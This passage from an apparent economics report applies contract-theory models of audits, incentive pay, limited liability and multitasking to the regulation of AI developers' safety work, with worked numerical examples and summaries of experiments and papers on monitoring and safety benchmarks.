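Strengthening incentives without improving the audit loses $0.33 million, because the manager bears much more risk. Improving the audit alone gains $0.25 million, and doing both gains $0.50 million. The two instruments are what economists call complements, meaning that each is worth more when the principal also uses the other.

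The numbers are also a reason for some caution about how much the stronger incentives contribute. The board gains $1.4 million when auditing gets cheaper, but $1.2 million of that is available without any change in effort or incentive strength. The move from 0.6 to 0.8 adds the other $0.2 million.

Audit precision rises with incentives, but spending on audits may not. In the example, the audit bill falls from $1.2 million to $0.8 million. Spending does rise when incentives rise because safety work has become more valuable. With *k* at 0.04 and *p* at 1.2 instead of 1, β is 0.8, *V* is 1/4 and the bill is $1.6 million. A government that comes to think accidents would be worse than it had assumed therefore has reason to increase both penalties and audit budgets.

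Audits and incentives can also move in opposite directions in this model when the agent's attitude to risk changes. Suppose the agent is a large company with *r* = 0.02, a hundredth of the manager's. With *k* at 0.04, β rises to 0.96 and the audit bill falls to about $0.2 million. Such a company needs very little auditing, as Harris and Raviv's result for risk-neutral agents would suggest, so the linear model supports auditing the people inside an AI company more strongly than it supports auditing the company itself.

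In a related model by Gürtler, the principal decides whether to invest in a performance measurement system. The investment is more worthwhile when incentives are strong, and the principal sets stronger incentives after investing. As a result, a noisier environment can lead to stronger incentives. Suppose, in the linear model, that the only available audit costs $1 million and lowers *V* to 1/8. If *V* would otherwise be 1/4, the board does better without the audit and sets β at 0.67. If *V* would otherwise be 1/2, the audit is worth buying, and the board sets β higher, at 0.8. If AI systems become harder to evaluate by ordinary means, the right response may be to start paying for serious audits and then tie larger payments to their results.

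### A substitution effect and a scale effect

In the linear model, *e* = β/*c* whatever the noise, so better audits reduce the risk premium but not the incentive strength β needed for a given level of effort. This seems to contradict the pass-or-fail model with limited liability, where a better audit cut the necessary fine from $33.3 million to $16.7 million.

Part of the contradiction comes from the units. In both models, the agent's expected gain from making the effort has to match its cost. With either audit, the expected gain from avoiding the fine was $10 million. In the linear model, *z* is scaled so that one unit of effort always adds one point to the average score, which makes β the expected gain per unit of effort. Noise spreads the scores out but doesn't change how much effort raises the average. In the pass-or-fail model, a poor audit reduces how much effort raises the chance of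 passing, so the fine has to be larger to keep the expected gain the same.

The rest of the disagreement is about whether the principal keeps asking for the same effort. In "Monitoring and Pay", an essay in Allgulin's *Supervision and Monetary Incentives* (1999), Allgulin and Tore Ellingsen question economists' long-held view that employers must pay poorly monitored workers well to stop them shirking, and can pay closely monitored workers less. They argue that this follows only if workers choose between working and shirking, or if something outside the model fixes the amount of effort.

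Their model has a risk-neutral employer and worker, and a floor *w*₀ below which pay cannot fall. Monitoring reveals the worker's effort with probability *m*. The employer sets an effort target and pays *w*, unless monitoring shows that the worker fell short, in which case it pays only *w*₀. A worker who is going to miss the target might as well do nothing, so the worker meets it only if

*m*(*w* − *w*₀) ≥ the cost of the effort

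When the effort target is fixed, more monitoring (*m*) allows lower pay (*w*), which is called the substitution effect. But cheaper monitoring also has a scale effect. It lowers the cost of obtaining effort, so the employer asks for more effort, which requires more pay and more monitoring.

*Monitoring and Pay* (Dittrich and Kocher 2011) tests the model in an experiment, and its parameters show the size of each effect. The employer's benefit from effort is 12*e*^(2/3), the worker's cost is *e*^(3/2), and monitoring with probability *m* costs 30*m*². The pay floor is 1. The employer's best plan is to ask for effort of 2.53, monitor 41% of the time and pay 10.9. If the cost of monitoring fell to 20*m*² and the employer still wanted effort of 2.53, it would monitor 47% of the time and cut pay to 9.7. But its best plan at the lower cost is to ask for effort of 3.79, monitor 57% of the time and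 pay 14.0. The substitution effect therefore lowers pay by about 1.2, while the scale effect raises it by about 4.3, more than three times as much.

Allgulin and Ellingsen show that the scale effect dominates whenever the benefit and cost of effort are both power functions like these. It also dominates if the benefit is proportional to effort and the proportional growth rate of the cost declines as effort increases. They note that rational and exponential cost functions can violate the second condition over some range, so the result holds often but not always.

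In AI policy, the two effects arise under different kinds of rule. A statute that lists the safeguards a developer must have holds effort roughly fixed, so better audits let the government use smaller penalties. A regulator that weighs benefits against enforcement costs when setting its demands would respond to better audits by demanding more effort, and might need larger penalties to get it.

The model also implies that improving a very poor audit can make the worker better off. If monitoring is impossible, the employer pays the minimum and gets no effort, and if it is perfect, pay just covers the effort. The worker earns a rent only between these extremes. A developer that now faces hardly any checks might therefore rationally welcome some, if rewards came with them.

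Another essay in Allgulin's thesis applies the theory to a regulator that monitors polluting firms and cannot raise the penalty above a cap. A firm's incentive to comply is the difference between the penalty for violating the standard and the fee it pays when it complies. Once the penalty is at the cap, the regulator can strengthen this incentive only by lowering the fee, and for some firms the best fee is negative, meaning a subsidy. The firms that need the strongest incentives receive both very accurate monitoring and a subsidy. By the same logic, a government that could not fine an AI start-up heavily might audit it closely and pay it for good results.

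The evidence from workplaces supports the theory less well. Most studies measure monitoring by the number of supervisors, and Allgulin and Ellingsen reject that measure because a firm may need many supervisors when monitoring is difficult. The audit bill that fell as precision rose is an example of the same problem. They accept only two studies as proper tests without controls for effort. Erica Groshen and Alan Krueger found that hospital nurses earned less where supervision was heavier, and Krueger found that fast-food franchises, whose owners presumably watch their staff more closely, paid less than company-owned outlets. Both results contradict Allgulin and Ellingsen's own prediction, as they acknowledge. However, the studies concern the level of pay rather than how strongly pay depends on a measurement, so they bear only indirectly on the linear model.

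### An experiment on monitoring and pay

Dittrich and Kocher tested the theory in a laboratory, where they could set the cost of monitoring and observe effort directly. They recruited 124 students at the University of Innsbruck for eight sessions of 15 rounds each. In each round, students acting as employers offered a wage, a probability of monitoring and a requested level of effort. Students acting as workers accepted or rejected the offers and then chose how much effort to make, at a cost to themselves. There were always two more workers than employers. The sessions varied the productivity of effort and the cost of monitoring, which gave four treatments with these predictions for selfish players:

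| Productivity | Monitoring cost | Monitoring probability | Wage | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 41% | 10.9 | 2.5 |
| Low | Low | 57% | 14.0 | 3.8 |
| High | High | 63% | 24.5 | 6.0 |
| High | Low | 88% | 31.7 | 9.0 |

The employers responded to higher productivity much as the theory predicts. When monitoring was expensive, they raised wages by about 14 points and the probability of monitoring by about 22 percentage points. Individual employers also tended to combine high wages with heavy monitoring. The correlation between the two averaged 0.26 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.33) and was positive for 43 of the 54 employers, though clearly positive for only 20.

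The response to cheaper monitoring is the more informative test because the substitution and scale effects oppose each other there. When monitoring became cheaper, employers with low productivity monitored about 21 percentage points more. The wages they offered rose by at most 1.5 points, compared with a predicted 3.1, and the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Dittrich and Kocher found good evidence that audits and pay rise together when effort becomes more valuable, but little evidence that pay rises when auditing becomes cheaper.

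The workers' behaviour supports complementarity in a different way. Some workers made more effort than self-interest required. They gave more of this extra effort when the wage was higher and there was some chance of monitoring, but a higher wage had no significant effect when there was no monitoring. At the same wage, employers who monitored earned between 5.6 and 6.0 points more per round. However, workers didn't respond to incentives as reliably as the model assumes. In 199 of the 795 accepted contracts, the wage and the monitoring were enough to make the requested effort worthwhile, but workers still fell short in 72 of those 199. The participants were students who earned €8.64 on average, so the experiment tests the logic but isn't a guide to how an AI company would react to a large fine.

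### Giving test results consequences

In AI policy, the corresponding view is that a developer should gain or lose something depending on what an audit finds. One version puts the burden of proof on the developer, so that weak evidence of safety counts against it. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) identify several such proposals in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. Marie Buhl and colleagues want developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system meets the regulator's standard. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and separately Paolo Bova and colleagues, propose markets in which developers must buy compliance services. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur study how statistical tests could meet legal burdens of proof. According to Singh and colleagues, the shared reasoning is that developers should bear the risk of showing that they comply because they know more about their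 models than regulators do.

Singh and colleagues turn this idea into a mechanism. A provider pays a fee *C* to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets the maximum price the provider can charge for its service, which depends on how its model does in tests and cannot exceed a cap *R*. The regulator designs the menu so that a provider whose model breaks the rules cannot expect to recover the fee from any licence, while every compliant provider can find one that earns more than the fee. Non-compliant providers then stay out by choice, and the regulator never has to prove a violation.

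In the simplest version, a provider earns *R* if it passes a test and nothing if it fails. The regulator must keep a non-compliant provider's chance of passing at or below *C*/*R*, where *C* is the fee. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the values in one of the experiments, that limit is 6%. Doubling the cap without changing the fee would lower the limit to 3%. A larger payment attracts more bluffing, so the test must be more precise. This resembles the monitoring intensity principle, but it doesn't depend on risk aversion.

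If test results arrive over time, the value of the licence can start at the fee and grow with the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the results if the model is as good as its provider claims, divided by their probability under the closest non-compliant alternative. Singh and colleagues tried this on image classifiers trained to tell land birds from waterbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by looking at the background. They compared an ordinary model with one trained to avoid this shortcut. The licence for the model trained to avoid the shortcut reached the cap, while the ordinary model's never recovered the fee. Almost all the difference came from the hard images, such as waterbirds on land, because both models did about equally well on the easy ones.

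Their main theorem is that such a mechanism can enforce a rule if and only if the set of non-compliant test distributions is closed and convex, which means roughly that any random mixture of failing models must also count as failing. Suppose a rule requires more than 75% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 100% and 60%, and another scores 60% and 100%. Both fail, but a provider that switches between them at random scores 80% for each group and passes without improving either model. The regulator could refuse all such mixtures, but that would also exclude some providers that do comply. It could instead regulate the average across groups, but then either model would pass on its own. Safety rules are often checklists on which every item must be met, and the theorem suggests that such rules are generally hard to enforce in this way.

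The mechanism assumes that providers know how their models will perform, care about average profit and can pay the fee in advance. It also takes each provider's model as given, so it separates good providers from bad ones but does not model the hidden effort that makes a model good. Effort is easy to add in the earlier pass-or-fail example, where an entry fee would remove the developer's rent without changing its incentive to work. The fee would be $5 million with the better audit and $20 million with the weaker one, so precise audits matter most for developers that cannot put up much money.

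Singh and colleagues also have the regulator fix the menu of licences before it sees any results. Zhu (2019) shows why that commitment matters, using a model where only the principal sees the monitoring data and decides what to report. Some kinds of extra information would tempt the principal to be too harsh, which would get a lot of effort at an excessive cost. Both parties foresee this and agree on a contract that limits punishment, so effort falls and the principal is worse off than with less information. A regulator that wants better audits to support stronger penalties may therefore have to publish the findings or let someone else apply the penalty.

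## The view that the principle gives no amount

Whether audits should replace incentive payments or grow along with them depends on the economic model. The informativeness principle does not determine this, because it establishes only whether a signal belongs in the contract, not how much to spend on getting it.

Holmström made this point in the paper that introduced the principle, noting that Proposition 3 "says nothing about how valuable y is". He could give only an upper bound on the signal's value and a rough guide to it.

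### An upper bound and a rough guide

No audit can be worth more than seeing the agent's effort directly. In the invented accident example, a government that could pay the developer but not fine it would save $980 million by seeing the effort, because it would no longer have to pay the developer's rent. But if the developer is risk-neutral and has $1 billion to lose, a fine for accidents secures the same effort without any rent. Seeing the effort would then save nothing, even though an audit adds the same information in both cases.

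Holmström adds that the bound is occasionally negligible, and cites an example by Mirrlees. For example, suppose effort raises the average result from zero to one, and luck adds noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The principal pays a flat wage but punishes the agent if the result falls below some threshold. The table shows penalties as losses of utility to the agent, in multiples of the burden of effort.

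| Threshold | Chance of punishment with effort | Chance without effort | Penalty needed | Average penalty with effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| −3 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 759 | 0.024 |
| −5 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 3.5 million | 0.003 |

The worse the result, the stronger the evidence of a lack of effort. A principal that punishes only disasters will almost never punish an agent that did the work, so it hardly has to compensate the agent for risk. By making the threshold more extreme and the penalty harsher, the principal can get as close as it likes to the first-best outcome using the result alone, which would make even a perfect audit worth almost nothing.

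This only works if penalties have no limit, and no company can pay millions of times the cost of its safety work. Holmström's model limits payments to the parties' wealth. Without such a limit there may be no best contract, since a rarer and harsher penalty can always improve on the last one.

His rough guide is that a signal is more valuable the more variation it causes in fₐ/f. He found this difficult to formalise, and believed the only general way to compare signals was the statistician David Blackwell's, which ranks one signal above another if it contains all of the other's information. Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked this way. The better audit in the earlier example passes 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones. Suppose a second audit passes 99% and 60%. A government that pays a bonus for passing would pay an average of $25.4 million with the second audit, against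 $15 million with the first. A government that fines failures might prefer the second, because the average fine on a careful developer would be $0.26 million instead of $1.67 million. Passing the first audit is stronger evidence of effort, but failing the second is stronger evidence of its absence, so their relative value depends on what the government does with the results.

### Why precision is hard to price

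A principal that wants to set an audit budget needs to know how much money a more precise signal would save. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) explain in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* that this is hard to work out because economists typically can't solve for the best contract in Holmström's general setting, so they can't calculate how it would change if the signal improved.

They study a case that they can solve. The agent is risk-neutral and its pay can't fall below zero. Pay can't fall as the performance measure rises, and it can't rise by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of measured performance. Under these conditions the best contract works like a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The agent gets nothing if the measure is below a threshold, and keeps every dollar above it. The principal sets the threshold as high as it can while still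 making effort worthwhile for the agent.

More precision directly lowers the value of the option in this contract, and therefore average pay, because the option's holder gains from very good luck and loses nothing from very bad luck. It can also either strengthen or weaken the agent's incentive to work.

Suppose effort adds $10 million to the performance measure on average, the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million, and a better audit would halve that standard deviation. The table, in millions of dollars, compares an agent with a high cost of effort to one with a low cost.

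| | Expensive effort | Cheap effort |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of effort | 6.84 | 0.75 |
| Threshold with the old audit | 0 | 20 |
| Average pay with the old audit | 10.83 | 0.83 |
| Average pay with the better audit, same threshold | 10.04 | 0.04 |
| Gain from effort with the better audit, same threshold | 8.05 | 0.04 |
| New threshold | 2.2 | 13.3 |
| Average pay at the new threshold | 7.93 | 0.75 |

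When effort is expensive, the agency problem is severe and the principal has to set a low threshold, so even a careless agent can collect a lot of money through luck. The better audit removes much of that luck. Working then gains the agent $8.05 million rather than $6.84 million, and the principal can raise the threshold.

When effort is only a small burden on the agent, the problem is mild and the threshold is so high that a careful agent reaches it only about one time in six. With less noise, a careful agent would reach the same threshold only about one time in forty. The agent would then have little reason to make the effort, so the principal has to lower the threshold to restore the incentive.

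The true saving is $2.90 million in the severe case and $0.08 million in the mild one, but a principal that ignored incentives would estimate it at $0.79 million in both. Chaigneau and colleagues find a similar error for a very small improvement in precision. At the high threshold in this example, the direct effect overstates the gain by a factor of 10.8.

The published version, *Does improved information improve incentives?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb 2018), shows that the contrast between severe and mild problems holds if the principal wants a fixed level of effort, but can fail if the principal also chooses the level. If the cost of effort climbs steeply, a principal who chooses the level settles for little effort and sets a threshold that is high relative to that effort. Greater precision then weakens incentives, even though the agency problem looks severe. The paper also finds that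 a principal may choose more precision than is best for society, so a rule that forces companies to disclose more could make matters worse.

### Exceptions to the principle

Even the principle's yes-or-no answer has exceptions, including under limited liability. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb show in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* that an informative signal may have no value if the agent's pay is already zero, because an unfavourable signal can't reduce it further.

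Suppose the government pays a bonus for passing the better audit and can't impose fines. If it audits developers again after they fail, it learns more about their effort. But a developer that fails once and then passes has a likelihood ratio of only 0.43, compared with 3 for one that passes at the first attempt, so the cheapest contract still pays it nothing and the money spent on the second audit is wasted. The second audit was useful in the earlier example only because the government could impose fines, and the audit made mistaken fines rarer.

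Another exception arises because Holmström's proof uses the first-order approach, which checks only that the agent would not gain from working slightly more or slightly less than intended. This check fails if the agent is tempted to do something quite different. *The Generalized Informativeness Principle* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that an informative signal can then be worthless.

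The published version, *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb 2019), gives the example of a manager who can invest in a sound project, shirk, or put the company's money into a pet project that will probably fail. If the real temptation is the pet project rather than shirking, a record of the manager's hours in the office has no value, even though it helps detect shirking. An audit of which project got the money does have value. Counting the hours an AI company's staff spend on safety would have the same weakness if the company were tempted to use those hours for research that mainly improves its products.

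To repair the principle, Chaigneau and colleagues require the signal to help distinguish the intended effort from every alternative, not just from slightly more or less effort. Their counterexample shows that even this is not always enough. In a version adapted to safety work, a developer can skimp on testing or on monitoring and saves the same amount either way. An auditor's signal is either red or blue.

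| | Good result, red | Good result, blue | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Skimps on testing | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Skimps on monitoring | 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% |

Paying more for a good result with a red signal discourages the developer from skimping on testing. To keep average pay the same, the principal has to pay less for a good result with a blue signal, which makes skimping on monitoring more attractive by the same amount, so the best contract does not depend on the colour. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that this exact balance almost never occurs, so a signal that meets their stricter condition nearly always has some value. But the value should be tiny when the balance is nearly exact, so the repaired principle is no better as a guide to a budget.

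The principle changes more fundamentally if the agent can separately adjust the odds of each combination of results and measurements, rather than choosing only its effort as in Holmström's model. The best contract then looks as if the principal were inferring the outcome it cares about, rather than what the agent did. A signal has value only if it improves that inference, so further signals add nothing if the contract can already depend on the outcome itself.

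This is roughly because such a flexible agent will produce whatever the contract rewards in the cheapest way it can find. For accidents whose cost a court can establish and the developer can pay, this would favour liability without audits. For catastrophes that exceed the developer's wealth, audits could still be useful, but only as predictors of harm, and a developer would deserve no credit for effort spent on safeguards that don't work. Real developers can't control the odds of an accident this finely, so they probably fall somewhere between the two models.

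### Models that give an amount

The principle gives no amount because it assumes that the signal is free. A model that includes a price for information, such as Demougin and Fluet's, can produce a budget.

Li and Yang (2020), in *Optimal incentive contract with endogenous monitoring technology*, study a principal who already has data on an agent's work and pays to sort it into grades. Their example is call centres, where software turns recorded conversations into ratings such as "satisfactory". Finer grades make it cheaper to motivate the agent but cost more to produce. The best system ranks the data by likelihood ratio and divides the ranking into bands, with higher pay for better bands.

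Li and Yang solve an example in which the agent's utility is the square root of its pay and the data are fairly weak evidence. The most favourable data are twice as likely with effort as without it, and the least favourable are two-thirds as likely. The table applies their solution to a task for which infinitely fine grading would reduce average pay to $24 million.

| Number of grades | Average pay ($m) | Saving from the last grade added ($m) |
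|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.0 | – |
| 3 | 25.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 24.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 24.3 | 0.2 |

If each extra grade costs $1 million, the principal should use three grades. Pass or fail achieves most of what grading can do here, and a fourth grade isn't worth its price. If processing gets cheaper, the principal uses at least as many grades, and average pay falls or stays the same. This is the substitution effect again, because the required effort is fixed.

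Li and Yang warn that their cost assumptions suit processing data but may not suit running experiments. Their model therefore fits an auditor that classifies a developer's existing logs better than one that designs new tests of the developer's AI systems.

*Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020) is a closer match for new tests. In its model, the principal starts with no information and can buy any number of independent signals at a constant price. The principal keeps a running score, which rises when the signals are better than the required effort would produce on average and falls when they are worse. The best plan is to stop buying signals as soon as the score reaches an upper or lower limit. The agent receives a base wage, plus a fixed bonus if the score reached the upper limit. An audit designed this way ends early if the evidence is clear and continues if it is mixed.

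The model gives a definite budget once the agent's attitude to risk is known. For example, if the agent's utility is the cube root of its pay, the base wage is zero, and only small changes in effort tempt the agent, then the upper limit is three times as far from the starting point as the lower limit. An agent that makes the effort therefore gets the bonus one time in four. In this case, the principal spends 60% of its total budget on monitoring and 40% on pay. If the price of signals doubles, the principal buys 24% fewer of them but spends 52% more on them.

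For a more risk-averse agent, whose utility is the fourth root of its pay, monitoring takes two-thirds of the budget. Georgiadis and Szentes show that if the agent minds risk much less, the principal can get arbitrarily close to the first-best outcome by very rarely paying a very large bonus. The right amount of monitoring therefore depends heavily on the agent's attitude to risk, which is hard to observe in a company's managers.

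A principal with a fixed monitoring budget still has to decide what to look for. *Dynamic Contracting with Flexible Monitoring* (Dai, Wang and Yang, 2024) models a principal who divides limited monitoring capacity between evidence that confirms effort and evidence that contradicts it. When the agent has little to gain from the rest of the relationship, the principal looks only for confirmation, as a basis for reward. An agent with more to gain also has more to lose, so the principal looks mainly for contradictory evidence, as a basis for punishment. By this logic, a government should audit a start-up mainly for evidence that would justify paying it, and should look mainly for grounds for a fine when it audits an established AI company.

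### The inputs for an AI developer

A government would need at least five inputs to set an audit budget for an AI developer, and it could estimate some of them much better than others.

| Input | Possible source of an estimate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of safety effort | Spending on staff and computing power, and revenue lost to delayed releases | Much safety work also improves the product |
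| Value of the effort | Expected harm with and without the safeguards | Catastrophes are too rare to provide a rate |
| Audit cost curve | Auditors' prices for audits of different depth | Prices leave out costs to the developer, such as exposed trade secrets |
| Likelihood ratios | Trials in which auditors search for faults that someone has planted | Planted faults may differ from those that real carelessness produces |
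| Liability limit | Company accounts, insurance cover and legal caps | A serious accident may destroy much of the wealth that would pay the fine |

The cost of effort, the audit cost curve and the liability limit are mostly matters of accounting, so a government with access to the developer's books could probably estimate each to within a factor of two or three. The likelihood ratios are harder to estimate, and errors in them can greatly change the estimated value of a better audit. In the earlier bonus example, replacing an audit that 60% of careless developers pass with one that 30% pass was worth $15 million. The replacement would be worth $75 million if 80% actually pass the old audit, and $5 million if only 45% do. A government that is unsure of that pass rate by 15 or 20 percentage points therefore can't tell whether to spend $5 million or $75 million on a better audit.

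The value of the effort is the most uncertain input, but a government doesn't always need to estimate it. Li and Yang, like Georgiadis and Szentes, take the required effort as given and look for the cheapest way to get it. If a law already lists the safeguards a developer must have, the government can plan its audits without estimating the harm from a catastrophe. Legislators still have to form some view of that harm when they choose which safeguards to require.

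## The view that safety work has too many parts to pay for

Most of the models so far treat safety effort as a single quantity, but at an AI company it has many parts. Auditors can check some of them, such as which tests the developer ran, which documents it filed and who has access to its models. They can hardly check others, including judgement about when to stop a training run, attention to unfamiliar risks, and candour inside the company. The multitask problem is that if the principal pays for the parts that auditors can measure, the agent may neglect the rest.

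Holmstrom and Milgrom introduced the standard model in 1991, using schoolteachers as an example. Supporters of paying teachers by their students' test scores expected them to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect creative thinking in favor of the basic skills on the test, and argued that a fixed salary would be better. A model with only one kind of effort cannot represent this objection.

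### A formula for two tasks

Return to the company's head of safety, who now divides effort between measurable work, t₁, and unmeasurable work, t₂. The auditor's score is t₁ plus noise, and the board pays a fixed sum plus β for each point. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the head of safety does some of both kinds of work, the best incentive strength is

β = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

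- B₁ and B₂ are the values to the board of one more unit of measurable and unmeasurable work.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which an extra unit of each kind becomes more costly to the agent as it does more of that kind.
- C₁₂ is the amount by which doing more of one kind raises the cost of an extra unit of the other. It is positive when the two compete for time and attention.
- r is the agent's aversion to risk, and σ₁² is the variance of the noise in the audit, previously called *V*.

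The board loses C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work it induces, so the numerator of the formula is the net value of that extra unit. If C₁₂ is zero, the formula reduces to the one for a single task.

If B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1 and C₁₂ is 0.8, each extra unit of measured work reduces unmeasured work by 0.8 units, for a net value of 0.2. If rσ₁² is 1, the best β is 0.2/1.36, or 0.147. A perfect audit of the measured work raises it to 0.2. If the two kinds of work did not compete, the best β would be 0.5 without the audit and 1 with it.

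Suppose the agent's personal cost, in units of $100,000, is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + 0.8t₁t₂ − 3.6(t₁ + t₂). The last term is the satisfaction that the head of safety gets from doing the job well. Without some such motive, nobody would do any unmeasured work.

| Pay rule | β | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Gain over flat pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| Best rule, noisy audit | 0.147 | 2.41 | 1.67 | $4,100 |
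| Best rule, perfect audit | 0.2 | 2.56 | 1.56 | $5,600 |
| One-task rule, noisy audit | 0.5 | 3.39 | 0.89 | −$19,400 |
| One-task rule, perfect audit | 1 | 4.60 | 0 | −$62,000 |

A board that ignored the unmeasured work and followed the one-task formula would do worse than one that offered flat pay. It would also do worse with the perfect audit than with the noisy one, because the perfect audit would lead it to set stronger incentives.

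Even a perfect audit of measured work would not stop the head of safety from neglecting unmeasured work. The head of safety does unmeasured work until the burden of another unit equals the satisfaction it brings, which gives t₂ = 3.6 − 0.8t₁. The audit's noise does not appear in this equation, so although a perfect audit lets the board get whatever level of measured work it likes, each extra unit still displaces 0.8 units of unmeasured work. If the board could audit both kinds perfectly, it would set β at 1 for both and get 2.56 units of each, a gain of $55,600 over flat pay. A perfect audit of the measurable part alone would produce a tenth of that gain.

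The multitask problem also lowers how much the board should spend on a more precise audit. Replacing the noisy audit with the perfect one is worth $25,000 if measurable work is the only task, but about $1,500 in this multitask example.

### When the best incentive is zero

In this example, the best β is negative if a unit of unmeasured work is worth more than 1.25 units of measured work. The board would then want to reward low audit scores. But anyone can get a low score on purpose, so in practice the board does best by paying a flat salary, even if the audit is perfect and free.

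Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worthless. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and care, so under a fixed price the owner can ask for a sensible mix. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed more profitable than an hour spent on care, so the builder stops taking care.

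This holds even if the builder is risk-neutral. The multitask argument therefore applies to AI companies as well as to the managers inside them.

But this result depends on how the two kinds of work interact. If C₁₂ were −0.8, each kind would make the other easier, and the best β with a perfect audit would be 1.8 instead of 0.2. This could happen if engineers who write up their tests carefully also notice more unfamiliar risks. People who disagree about whether audits will turn safety into box-ticking or teach good habits are disagreeing about the sign of C₁₂.

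This is consistent with Holmström's theorem, which concerns an agent with one kind of effort and does not imply that incentives should be strong. In the numerical example, a board that sets β correctly still gains from a better audit. But it no longer follows that more information justifies much stronger incentives, or that stronger incentives produce more safety. When the audit becomes perfect, measured work rises from 2.41 to 2.56 units and unmeasured work falls from 1.67 to 1.56. If the board has underestimated the value of unmeasured work, and a unit of it is worth more than 1.25 units of measured work, the company becomes less safe while its audit scores improve.

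### Experiments on quantity and quality

The theory predicts that people who earn a bonus for quantity will let quality slip if nobody can trace poor quality to them. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on this prediction in five Chinese factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing. Their managers recorded each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the goods and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and noted which worker had produced it.

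Each worker spent one round with a bonus for hourly output above a target and another with only a letter of encouragement. Half had the bonus first. The bonus came to about 40% of base pay and raised output by 16% compared with the letter, but the defect rate rose by 72%.

The effect depended on how the factory normally paid its workers. The bonus raised output by 29% and the defect rate by 97% among workers on a fixed hourly wage. Among those already on piece rates, output rose by less than 4% and the change in defects was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues (2018) report the same contrast in the published version. Their explanation is that piece-rate workers already had a reason to favour quantity, so a further bonus changed little. Safety researchers on fixed salaries are more like the hourly workers, although packing clocks for a short-term bonus is very different from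 a career in AI safety.

Earlier studies had found weaker effects or none. When experimenters in Kenya and India paid teachers for their students' results, the measures that did not affect pay did not get worse. Hong and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on what people think others can see. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories paid for quantity on tasks where managers could observe quality, and quality did not fall. Similarly, when an economics journal paid referees to meet a deadline, their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

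If this explanation is right, an auditor can protect some kinds of safety work by making them visible, without any payment attached. An agent that expects to deal with the principal again has reason to worry about what the principal sees. This is a reason to audit broadly, even where the findings are too vague to put in a contract.

### Precise measures of the wrong thing

A score can also respond to the wrong kind of effort. George Baker's 1992 paper *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* and Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie's 1994 paper on the congruity of performance measures distinguish this fault from noise. In Baker's model the agent is risk-neutral, but the principal still weakens incentives because the measure rewards some actions more than they are worth.

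Suppose a developer can build real safeguards or practise for a safety test. The two activities cost the same and do not compete for attention. Only the safeguards have value, but a unit of either raises the score by one point, and the score has no noise. The best β is 0.5. The developer does as much practising as real work, and the parties get half the gain they would get if the principal saw everything. They would also get half with a noisy score that responds only to real safeguards, if rσ² = 1. If practising raises the noiseless score three times as fast as real work does, the best β is 0.1 and the parties get a tenth of the gain.

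In general, the share of the gain that a noiseless measure can achieve is the squared cosine of the angle between the mix of activities that raises the score fastest and the mix that raises safety fastest. That angle is 45 degrees in the first case and about 72 degrees in the second. Making the same test more precise does not reduce it.

If an auditor can also measure how much the developer practised for the test, the principal can pay for the score and deduct for the practising. This restores the whole gain when both measures are precise. Feltham and Xie show that extra measures can be valuable for this reason as well as for reducing risk. Their result is similar to the informativeness principle, and it favours a variety of tests over a single very precise one.

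Compliance audits can also create the wrong incentives. A Cato Institute article on public procurement in Chile explains how checklists may discourage officials from using the most regulated procedures. Auctions have more steps than direct contracts, so officials who run them have more chances to make a mistake that an auditor will find. Similarly, suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance of a paperwork error in each safety procedure it adopts. Its chance of at least one error is 5% with five procedures and 18% with twenty. A fine for any error would make the more thorough developer pay more on average.

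### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models, are the usual candidates for a safety score. If a benchmark score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a developer can earn a safety payment for work it would have done anyway to improve its product.

Ren, Basart and colleagues made this a prominent concern in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined 26 chat models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of capability, and checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed it. The rank correlation was 79% for MT-Bench and 62% for Chatbot Arena, two tests of how well a model's answers satisfy people. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two supposed measures of alignment looked much like further tests of capability. Ren and colleagues called it "safetywashing"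 to present capability gains as progress on safety.

Later results are more mixed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with capability than with one another, but not always in the same direction. More capable models did markedly worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. A payment based on those scores would therefore not reward capability, but it might reward a developer for making its model less useful.

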